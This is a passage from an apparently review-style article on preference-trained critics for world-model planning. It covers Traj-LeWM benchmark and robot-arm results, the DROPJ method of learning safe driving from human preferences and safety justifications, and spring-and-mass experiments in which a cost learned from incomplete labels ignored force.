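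They tested every stage on the four simulated tasks described earlier: Push-T (block pushing), Cube (cube moving), Reacher (the two-jointed arm) and Two-Room (the doorway). The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | Score used for planning | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | Two-Room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | Latent distance | 96 | 74 | 86 | 87 | 85.8 |
| With artificial pairs | Latent distance | 96 | 79 | 80 | 94 | 87.3 |
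| With all pairs | Latent distance | 98 | 80 | 84 | 94 | 89.0 |
| With all pairs | Path cost | 78 | 69 | 94 | 80 | 80.3 |
| With all pairs | Both | 99 | 88 | 93 | 94 | 93.5 |

The second and third rows don't use the critic to plan. They improve on the first because training on the artificial pairs also changes the encoder that turns images into vectors, which changes the latent distances. This better representation accounts for 3.2 of the 7.7 points gained on average, and scoring paths accounts for the other 4.5. The split varies greatly between tasks. On Two-Room the whole gain comes from the representation, while on Reacher the representation slightly hurts performance and the path cost adds nine points.

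On its own, the preference-trained critic does worse on average than latent distance, beating it only on Reacher. It seems to provide information that latent distance lacks, but not enough to replace it. Another test supports this. The researchers paired successful and failed candidates whose latent distances from the goal were nearly the same, and the path cost ranked the successful one first in 83% to 94% of pairs, depending on the task.

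The table doesn't include a planner with a path cost trained only on artificial pairs, so it's unclear how much the ranking depends on the real failures. LeWorldModel also had no equivalent of the extra attempts in the simulator, although the researchers kept those attempts out of the world model's training data. The final success rates come from 150 episodes per task, which gives a margin of error of about five points either way for Cube, so the 14-point gain there is more convincing than the 3-point gain on Push-T.

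The researchers also tested Traj-LeWM on a physical robot arm. Each of 20 tasks asked the arm to reach the position shown in an image from 1.5 seconds later in a recording. Traj-LeWM succeeded 14 times and LeWorldModel 10 times, and collisions ended two of Traj-LeWM's attempts and four of LeWorldModel's. If Traj-LeWM solved every task that LeWorldModel solved and four others, two equally good methods would still split those four tasks at least this unevenly one time in eight by chance. The researchers call the result preliminary. They didn't test the new representation without the path cost on the robot, so the cause of any improvement there is unknown.

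### Human preferences over imagined driving

None of these critics learned from people comparing the rollouts that a planner would later have to rank. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, trained one that did. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

1. A world model learns from 600 recorded drives in a simulated racing game.
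2. A person drives inside the world model for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose.
3. The person compares 500 pairs of short clips from these imagined drives, and a reward model learns from the answers.
4. The planner samples many sequences of steering and braking, rolls them out in the world model and carries out the first few actions of the one with the highest total reward. It then plans again.

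The person also gives a *justification*, a reason for the preference. For each clip, the person says whether the driving is safe, and chooses between the clips only if both are. The label $\mu$ is 1 if only the first clip is safe, 0.75 if both are safe and the first is better, and 0.5 if neither is safe. With $p$ as the predicted probability that the first clip is better, the loss is

$$-\mu \log p - (1-\mu)\log(1-p)$$

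which is smallest when $p = \mu$. For two safe clips, this puts the best gap between their total rewards at $\log 3$, or about 1.1. When only one clip is safe, no finite gap is best.

Kazantzidis and colleagues prove that safety has more influence on training, which is weaker than their stated theorem that reward models trained this way prioritize safe behaviour. When the model gives both clips in a pair equal odds of being preferred, a label of 1 produces twice the gradient of a label of 0.75. This doesn't guarantee that the planner will choose a safe route over a much faster one. Because two unsafe clips get a label of 0.5, the model also learns to treat a wheel on the grass and a long skid across it as equally bad.

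To find out which parts of the method helped, the researchers compared it with simpler versions and with ReQueST, an earlier method. ReQueST uses optimization to generate informative clips, then asks a person to label individual moments as good, neutral or unsafe. The table shows how much feedback each method needed to produce its best model.

| Method | Source of clips | Feedback | Answers | Time answering (minutes) |
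|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Optimization | Labels | 3,675 | 102 |
| DROS | Person driving | Labels | 2,205 | 61 |
| DROP | Person driving | Preferences | 500 | 59 |
| DROPJ | Person driving | Preferences and safety | 500 | 66 |

The driving score rewarded new stretches of road and subtracted points for leaving the road. Letting a person drive gave higher scores than ReQueST, but over ten test drives the difference could have been chance ($p = 0.06$). After about 20 minutes of feedback, preferences gave considerably higher scores than labels that took a person the same time. For its safest model, ReQueST kept the person waiting about four hours while a computer generated the clips.

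Preferences alone did not make the car clearly safer. DROPJ's car spent significantly less time on the grass than DROP's ($p = 0.004$) because it slowed down for turns. But this caution gave it a significantly lower driving score than a version of DROP that let people call two clips equal.

These versions all used the same planner, so the differences come from the feedback, not extra search. The comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining error comes from the critic, because the researchers didn't run the same planner with the game's true score. An agent that learned from the true score by trial and error drove best, but it spent about 50,000 time steps on the grass during training.

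The justifications also changed which labeling mistakes did harm. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, DROPJ's driving got only slightly worse, while DROP's got much worse. These errors can move DROPJ's labels only between 0.25 and 0.75, whereas errors about safety can move them anywhere from 0 to 1. DROPJ remained somewhat robust with 10% of the safety answers wrong, but it broke down beyond 15%.

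A further test suggests that the critic's safety judgements depended partly on colour. The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much less well when they changed both. All the driving took place in a computer game, including the trajectories that the paper calls "real-world". The main models learned from one person's answers, though a second person later labelled some of the same clips.

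### What the preferences leave out

In the spring-and-mass experiments by Krupa and colleagues, the controller knows the exact equations of motion and finds the best plan directly, so any difference in the result must come from the learned cost. The drawback is that the preferences come from a formula rather than a person. The table covers the first experiment, and its last column shows each controller's average true cost divided by that of a controller given the formula.

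| Training pairs | Test pairs ordered correctly (%) | Relative true cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 92.0 | 1.36 |
| 60 | 94.8 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 95.0 | 1.23 |
| 400 | 99.4 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 99.8 | 1.01 |

More pairs usually led to better control, but the cost trained on 100 pairs controlled the masses less well than the one trained on 60, even though it was slightly more accurate. The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because, for each row, the researchers trained 20 costs from different starting points and kept the one that did best on the test pairs.

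In the second experiment, on settling time, the formula breaks ties in favour of the trajectory with the lower peak force. The researchers also trained costs without this tie-break and removed the limits on how hard the controller could push.

| Cost learned from | Median time steps to settle | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|
| No pairs (random weights) | 10 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 pairs, speed with the tie-break | 8 | 2.38 |
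| 1,000 pairs, speed only | 5 | 6.38 |

When the preference pairs were labeled only by speed, the controller settled the masses in half the time it took with random weights, but it pushed twelve times as hard. This was a success by the labeling standard, which ignored force. Adding a tie-break that applied only when two trajectories settled equally fast cut the peak force by more than half. A person who compared trajectories by watching the masses move might never notice the force, and their labels would then not train the learned cost to limit it.
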